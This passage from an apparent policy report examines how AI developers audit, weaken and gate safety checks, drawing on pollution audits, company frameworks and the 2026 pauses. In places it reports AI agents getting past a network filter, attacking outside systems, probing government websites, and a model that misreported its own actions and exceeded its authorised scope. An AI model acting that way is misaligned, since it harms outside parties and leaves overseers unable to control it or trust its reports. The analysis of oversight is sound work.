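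Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
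- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, a step called a back-check. Half of these visits took place within 10 days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

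Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an important air pollutant, but the surprise visits found that 59% did.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
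| Particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it), as auditors reported them | 73% | 39% |
| The same, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that firms auditing plants under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution under the new rules than under the old ones, so the result can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme.

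About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

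The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could still pay an auditor on the side. If plants chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. The pool's money was raised for the study, so the experiment also doesn't show whether an industry would agree to pay into one.

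Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy in AI auditing. A second team could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on the same saved version of the model, or reread a sample of the same logs. This would catch an auditor who hadn't done the work. It would be less useful for judging skill than it is in pollution testing, where two honest teams should get similar readings from a chimney, because two honest red teams often find different faults in the same model.

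Random assignment would be harder in AI. The Gujarat scheme could draw on dozens of audit firms, but very few groups can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and developers have legitimate security reasons to screen them. Setting a fair fee also wouldn't be enough. A short testing period can keep an AI auditor from running the necessary tests, just as a low fee can, and even a well-funded auditor can get only four days.

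### Four ways to organise the work

Proposals for AI audits differ mainly in who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who supervises the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-approved private verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | The licensing agency |
| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators |
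| Levy-funded pool | The fund | Developers, by formula | The fund and an accreditation body |
| Client-paid auditors under public inspection | The developer | The developer | A public oversight body |

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed licensed verifiers in June 2025 and later helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions on them. Licensing is attractive because private firms can hire quickly and pay market salaries, while the state sets the standard and can withdraw a licence. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they had state certification and could lose it. Licensing does little to prevent false reports if developers can choose the most lenient licensed firm and nobody repeats its work.

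Government testers don't need the developer's business, and their government may be able to act on what they find. In June 2026, as Hashim describes, the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 over cyber risks and approved access customer by customer, which no private auditor could do. Hashim welcomed the intervention but pointed out that officials had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. The main weakness of government testing is that, without such a standard, the result can depend on who is in office. Public institutes may also struggle to match a salary of half a million dollars. Google has proposed a compromise in which the government oversees audits of frontier models.

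A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat design. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that leading developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund that selects and pays assessors. At mid-2025 spending levels, that was about $10 million to $50 million per company, and the top figure is more than three times METR's contributions for 2024. The amount would rise as the companies spent more. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would have to leave a company after a set period. But Koivula and Tlaie look to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, to start the fund. Companies that contribute voluntarily can stop paying when the fund hires an assessor they dislike, so contributions would have to become compulsory for the fund to be independent.

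The fourth design would copy how company accounts are audited. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of American public companies under a nonprofit oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. This would be the easiest system to expand, because developers already have the money and can sign contracts at once. But developers would still choose their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left that out of the act. Britain does require rotation for listed companies. An oversight body would also need agreed rules for a proper audit, which accountants have and AI auditors don't.

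Some evidence from ratings agencies suggests that who pays matters even among professional firms. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California bills, one creating what CNBC calls a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent verifiers and the other a state register of AI auditors. These descriptions match SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 takes the licensed-verifier route, while AB 1405 is closer to the system for auditing company accounts, although a register provides much less oversight than inspections of auditors' work. The 2025 text of both bills left clients to choose and pay their auditors. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and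 OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them.

The pool does the most of the four to remove the conflict of interest, and it could pay licensed private firms. When Anthropic hired Accenture, it said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A federal law could get much of the benefit by keeping the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers but having the Commerce Department assign them and recheck a sample of their work.

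### Are weak audits better than none?

Some critics think that early audits mainly benefit the companies. Former government evaluators and other experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). An audit on the developer's terms can do harm, because customers and legislators may take a favourable report as a reason to ask fewer questions. Yet the companies and evaluators who spoke to NPR agreed that evaluation science can't yet ensure that AI systems behave as people intend.

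The usual reply is that good standards can't be written until someone has done the job. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Freedman expects the companies to find it "really difficult" to work this out alone, but thinks they should practise while the government's role is unclear. METR already has some experience, having published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In one, METR found that part of a report didn't support its own conclusion, which suggests that it doesn't approve the reports automatically.

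Safety inspection has started small and grown before. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices.

Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on practice alone. Its audit system had run for 13 years when the experiment began, and the auditors had mostly become good at reporting readings just under the limit. If a boiler exploded after a careless inspection, everyone would know whom to blame, but a false pollution reading had no consequences for the auditor until somebody measured again. Most mistakes in AI audits are likely to resemble the false reading, since an overlooked flaw may never cause an incident that anyone can trace back to the audit.

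Weak audits are worth having if somebody checks them and readers can tell how weak they are. Auditors can already help readers judge this by reporting who paid them, how many days they worked and what the developer refused to show them.

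## When have developers skipped or weakened a check, and why?

Developers have weakened checks by shortening tests, deciding that a rule didn't cover the model in question, or rewriting the rule, but they have seldom refused a check outright. Auditors often measure a developer against its own policy, which the developer can change. The reason developers most often give is competition. But in summer and autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic imposed delays on themselves, which competition alone wouldn't explain.

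### What two scorecards found

The fullest count of kept promises covers the White House pledge of July 2023, which 16 companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers scored every company separately, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. Companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

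The best-kept commitment, at 92%, was to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace their origin. That figure overstates the industry's performance, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%. The worst-kept commitment was to protect model weights from theft, on which 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible, because with 11 zeros and no full marks the average can't exceed 21%.

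A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, though the company may have acted privately. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Those reasons don't apply to bug bounties, which outsiders can't join unless they know about them, yet Wang and colleagues scored that commitment at just 34%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks in the pledge.

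The scores can't show whether the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the pledge's commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

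Five of the nine developers had published safety frameworks. The reviewers found that these frameworks set few numerical thresholds and provided little independent authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, for instance, executives can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

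The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and one indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company that disagrees with that call scores worse, so the letter grades partly reflect a view about how cautious developers should be. The finding about pause pledges is more solid because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

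### OpenAI's shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the work had become less thorough and lacked resources, and sources attributed this to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

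OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, which takes custom data and outside experts, but it had reportedly done this only for older, less capable models. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of models. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the versions it released.

OpenAI defended itself mainly by pointing to automated testing. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to become faster. It would run automated tests often enough to keep up, and experts would do slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured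 the right things.

Some of this is fair, since software does save time and six months is a strange standard for every later release. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI would run the expensive tests on weaker models and skip them on stronger ones. No rule at the time set a minimum length for a test, so OpenAI could keep its promise to test while giving testers less and less time.

### The clause about rivals

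The same update added a way to relax safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
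- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another company raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Refusing to help a would-be attacker achieves less if the attacker can get the same help from another company. Critics were unconvinced, according to Fortune (2025), which cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

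*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implied comparisons with rivals' models in frameworks besides OpenAI's, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and colleagues accept the basic logic but doubt that a company could apply it correctly. OpenAI would have to measure a rival's model and the strength of its safeguards from outside, and developers have trouble measuring either even for their own products.

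The total risk may also rise even if the rival really is careless. Some harms, such as a chatbot worsening a user's mental illness, grow with the number of people exposed, so two popular products with weak safeguards do more damage than one. Small increases compound too. If each revision added 5% to the risk and every company called that insignificant, ten revisions would add 63%. Because several companies have similar clauses, one careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards at the same time.

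The conditions have some value because OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, which gives outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions are met.

### xAI's deadline and its threshold

xAI was among the companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came out in August, six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher, who records no explanation from xAI for the delay.

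In its August framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. That is a poor excuse, since a coding agent acts on real systems and a lie about what it has done could be harder to catch than a lie in conversation. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

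The missed deadline shows how little forces a developer to meet a voluntary date. The number did let outsiders spot the problem almost immediately. But that scrutiny also gives developers a reason to avoid numbers, and most thresholds were still vague when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked a year later.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had promised more than any other developer. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The October 2024 revision, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, restated this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Williams and colleagues point out that the same revision made an exception if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection.

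Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main argument was that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slows down alone falls behind while the danger remains. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

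Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, gave another reason. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had them could trigger a ruinous pause. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure. His argument identifies a real flaw in if-then commitments, which is that developers are more tempted to misjudge a test when the result would have more severe consequences for them. But Anthropic could have addressed this by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Removing the consequence relieves the pressure but makes the threshold matter less.

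Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though the panel still graded Anthropic's framework the best of the nine. In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that, so the clarification gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

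SB 53 didn't prevent the change. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. Anthropic had praised SB 53 because companies could no longer abandon such commitments quietly, yet it kept its own strongest commitment in the voluntary policy and openly dropped it eight weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further. A lawyer would probably advise any client to keep the two separate. Companies can therefore revise their ambitious promises as easily as before, because the law makes only the modest ones binding.

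### A game with two companies

Competition can lead two developers to drop a check that both would like to keep, as a simple game shows. Suppose each has a model ready and must decide whether to spend another month testing it. In each pair of numbers, the first is one developer's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

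If the rival tests, the company gets 3 points by testing and 4 by skipping the test, because skipping lets it reach customers first. If the rival skips, the company gets 1 point by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better by one point either way. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2 points each, when they would have had 3 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't help, because breaking it still earns the extra point.

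Suppose skipping the test always brings a penalty of 1.5. Skipping alone then yields 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from testing. Skipping when the rival also skips yields 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 from testing. Testing is now better whatever the rival does, so both companies test and neither is penalized. Any certain penalty above 1 would have the same effect. If a company had an even chance of escaping the penalty, it would have to be above 2, so much depends on how large and how likely real penalties are.

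Anthropic's account of its position in February 2026 matches the 1 in the table, where a developer keeps the rule, its rivals don't, and it loses ground. The game also explains why developers ask for a rule that binds everyone. The Future of Life Institute writes in the introduction to its index that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of slowing down or pausing. Each made this conditional on well-resourced competitors, including those in China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

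This crude model leaves out reputation, which could be worth more than the point a company gains by skipping a check. Williams and colleagues suggest that a record of safety can attract customers and talented staff, and protect a company after an accident.

It also leaves out the accident itself. If skipping a test led to an accident that lowered each company's payoff by 1.5, a company's own loss would deter it from skipping exactly as the penalty does. Losses to its rival or the public would not affect its choice, however large. An accident that discredits the whole industry therefore deters each company less than it would if that company bore the whole loss.

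Within a company, the people who run the tests may also want something different from the people who set the launch date, and researchers can argue, resign or talk to reporters.

The model's largest omission is that developers face the same choice again at every release. Suppose each tests as long as the other does, and both skip forever once either has skipped. A company that skips gains one point now and loses one point at every later release. If it values each release at least half as much as the one before, it does at least as well by testing. OpenAI's clause about rivals could work as a mild threat of this kind, but only if each company can see what the other is doing. A developer that wrongly concludes its rival has lowered its safeguards may lower its own and prompt the rival to follow.

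### Why companies accepted delay in 2026

Beginning in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly volunteered to lose time, which the one-shot game predicts no company will do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the stoppages of July and August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports the September pause, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports the cancelled launch.

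| When | What stopped | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI: use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July to late August | Anthropic: all cyber evaluations | Anthropic was checking its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | The attack, and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability |
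| September | OpenAI: all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot |
| Late September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI wrote that these stoppages caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

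Incidents fit the timing of the stoppages best, since each stoppage followed an accident or a worrying result within weeks. But earlier that summer, incidents had not been enough to stop OpenAI, which kept testing after the warnings of late June and early July. By late July there was a victim outside the company, and the public was about to find out. Because the harm and the attention came together, we can't tell from the July stoppage which mattered more.

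In September, OpenAI stopped far more work than it had in June, even though the agent that queried a chatbot caused no reported harm. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, before the model could do damage in public. OpenAI seems to have raised its estimate of the damage a missed warning could do. In the game, a 30% chance of an accident that takes 5 points from the skipper has the same effect, on average, as a certain penalty of 1.5 points. July's accident also harmed OpenAI itself, because its agents had broken into its own systems.

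Publicity still played some part. The Associated Press linked the September pause to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. But not every pause depended on publicity. In July OpenAI described restoring limited internal access to a model built for long tasks, after adding safeguards. The low-severity incidents it listed included an attempt by the model to get into other employees' computing systems without a good reason.

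There is less evidence that pressure from staff led to these pauses. The public record doesn't show that employees forced any of them, and the dispute over the three dismissed safety workers came afterwards, in October. OpenAI's new rule on unresolved alerts does give employees a real say in when work stops.

Existing law explains little, since California's officials decided that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI even to report the attack. OpenAI's written framework may have mattered more. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical capability, and on 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached that level. It then halted the Astra work that fell short of its new security standard. This is the best evidence in the period that a threshold written in advance can lead a company to stop work at an awkward moment, although the two-week training pause went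 beyond what the framework clearly required.

Expected government action is another plausible reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though no company document confirms it. A developer loses less by delaying a risky launch if it expects the government to block it anyway. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and the White House had held back GPT-5.6. The FRONTIER Act, introduced three days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, would give officials a permanent power to suspend models.

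This restraint probably arose because a frightening accident made skipping checks look risky for the company itself, and publicity and the prospect of government action added to the risk. If so, the restraint could fade as the accident recedes. It was also limited. If AI capabilities double every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling, and Anthropic was also losing time to repairs. OpenAI still launched Astra in early September. It had accepted weeks of delay to secure its own research, yet it gave SecureBio less time than agreed for the outside biology test.

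## What makes a check part of routine work?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work in 2026 because something had alarmed people inside the companies. A routine check also has to work when nobody is alarmed. Developers try to arrange this with a release gate, which a model can't pass until named people have seen agreed evidence and approved it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two such gates. A model needs one safety review to move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release.

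### Inside a release gate

A review needs a trigger, usually added computing power, a gain in capability or elapsed time. Computing power is easy to measure, but nobody knows how large an increase is safe. *A brief assessment of OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, pointed out that in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computing power. A risky ability might emerge over a threefold increase, which wouldn't have triggered a test under Anthropic's old fourfold rule. Computing power also misses changes that need little training, such as giving a model new tools. A capability trigger can catch those, but only if the developer already runs some test on every version. A fixed date is the crudest trigger, but also the hardest to dispute. It makes sense to use all three and start the review at whichever comes first.

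The trigger should start a set of automated tests, because a test that someone has to request is easy to skip when time is short. Software can compare each score with a fixed limit or with the previous model's score. Comparing with the previous model is useful when nobody can agree on a limit. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI could see that the new model was worse without deciding how much deception is too much.

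Any fixed set of tests goes out of date. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and restored access once the model and its safeguards had improved. With a good gate, developers do this routinely, and each incident adds a test that later models must pass.

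Someone then has to sign off. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The safety group therefore has to persuade people who also want the launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, instead gives safety staff a direct say over training runs. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the head of safety, a senior research leader and the chief scientist review each run, and any one of them can veto it. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power doesn't rest with one level of management.

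Some blocks take effect without anyone's signature. Under the September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule alone wouldn't have stopped the run that led to the Hugging Face attack, because on-call staff answered the June alert and decided the run could continue. The automatic pause only covers unanswered alerts, so staff still have to judge the others correctly.

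The gate should leave a record of which version the developer tested, what the tests found, who approved it and who objected. OpenAI also recommends write-once storage for its agents' transcripts, so that nobody can edit them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

Every gate needs an official way to grant exceptions, for instance when an update fixes a security flaw in a model that customers already use. Otherwise, staff will find a way around the gate. A sound exception would have a stated reason, a named approver outside the launch team and an expiry date, and would be reported to the board. OpenAI did something similar after July. It stopped a whole class of research work, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on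 hold over cyber risks* (2026). A general stop with narrow exceptions is safer than letting everything continue while staff look for the dangerous cases, though it delays more work.

### When launches come weeks apart

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. OpenAI planned a shorter gap between GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, and GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October. If an independent evaluation takes 20 business days, or about a month, a monthly release schedule leaves testers no time between models.

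Delays grow faster than the number of launches. Suppose one team tests one model at a time, each test takes *T* working days, and models arrive at random. If the team is busy for a share *u* of the year, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a test begins as

W = T × u / (2(1 − u)).

If each test takes 20 days and the team works 250 days a year, testing five models a year keeps it busy 40% of the time, and a model waits about 7 days on average. With ten models, the team is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is 40 days. Planning can shorten the queue, since developers know roughly when their own models will be ready. But the team still needs spare time, which looks like waste in a budget and is easy to cut. Developers also need to reserve computing power for tests in advance, because safety staff who request it model by model have to compete with the next training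 run every time.

Managers are tempted to shorten a check when a queue forms. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models appropriately during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, also thought that moving straight from one launch to the next kept the company from taking the care it needed, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

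Frequent launches do help safety in one way, because a developer loses less by skipping one. A developer that releases a model every year might lose months by holding one back, but a developer with another model due in a few weeks loses only those weeks. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6 Astra's successor was probably easier because Astra had been out for less than a month.

Periodic risk reports, such as Anthropic's, take some of the slower work off the launch schedule, so companies can take the time they need and look at risks from several models together. OpenAI also reconsiders the model reports it writes under EU rules at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But with monthly launches, about six models could come out between two half-yearly reports, so a fixed schedule needs a second trigger. OpenAI must revise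 a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises its risk.

The EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model also saves time by letting developers focus outside testing on the models that have changed most. But small changes add up, so developers should compare each update with the last model that outsiders fully tested, not with the previous version. Making this comparison instead would add almost no work.

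### Internal audit

Safety staff who run a gate under deadline pressure may not notice, or may not want to report, that it has become a formality. Internal auditors, who are employees or contractors who test whether a company's own controls work, can check for this. They report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies normally have them. The EU Code requires signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose the auditor.

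Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels.

| Level | What the auditor examines | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour; whether filters withstand attack | Fast | High |
| System | Whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Moderately | Medium |
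| Governance | Who makes decisions, who can override them, and whether the company follows its own policy | Slowly | Low |

Outside evaluators already do much of the model evaluation, so internal auditors could add more by auditing the launch approval process. They might pull the files on ten past launches and check whether every test had finished before anyone signed off, and whether exceptions had expired on time. This would not delay any launches, and it would give staff a reason to keep accurate files, since they would know that someone may read them later.

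Paperwork alone can mislead an auditor. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit bureau, which had risk registers and incident procedures but failed to patch known vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor of an AI developer should therefore also test the controls, for example by triggering a false alert at night and timing the response.

In-house auditors understand the company and have access to its confidential information, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. A consulting firm looks more independent but knows less about the systems. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Yearly audits are normal in other industries, but they estimate that training compute, a rough proxy for capability, doubles about every six months, so some findings would be out of date before the next audit.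 Even a limited review after an incident takes six to eight weeks, longer than the gap between OpenAI's last two planned launches. Yearly audits therefore suit governance and the more stable systems, with automated checks for whatever changes faster.

This proposal is based on other industries, and Gomez and colleagues don't present a trial at an AI company. It also depends on a board that will act. The paper cites earlier work warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

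### Safety cases

A gate also needs a rule for what counts as enough evidence. One option is to require a safety case, the kind of argument that OpenAI has asked its outside assessors to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. A safety case has to spell out each step from the test results to the conclusion, which readers would otherwise have to work out themselves. Suppose a developer argues that a training run is safe because its agents can't reach the internet, and supports this by showing that a red team tried to get out and failed. If someone later finds a way out, everyone can see which conclusion no longer holds.

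OpenAI's September post says developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the guidelines, the document covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the document's argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The senior leaders responsible for the run are accountable for the document in their performance reviews, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone discovers a new problem that might invalidate the argument, the developer starts a plan to pause every affected run.

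The dissent is the best part of this design, because people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead and can easily collect only the evidence that favours it. But the person who writes the dissent has to feel safe doing so. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they asked for clear procedures. OpenAI denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even if OpenAI is right about the three, employees who can't tell what could get them dismissed will probably write milder dissents.

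OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and other procedures cover internal and external deployment. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that these and other new requirements were slowing its releases. This suggests that the reviews have some effect, although OpenAI is the only source for the slowdown.

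### The surgical checklist

Medicine has already tried to make a promising safety practice universal. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist is designed to improve communication and consistency in the operating theatre. The original study, by Haynes and colleagues (2009), compared surgical patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after the checklist was introduced. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied its adoption across a whole province in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They asked hospitals when they had started using a checklist, then used administrative health records to compare the three months before with the three months after.

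| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| How hospitals came to use the checklist | As part of the study | Mandatory adoption |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, no significant change after |
| Complications | 11% before, 7% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

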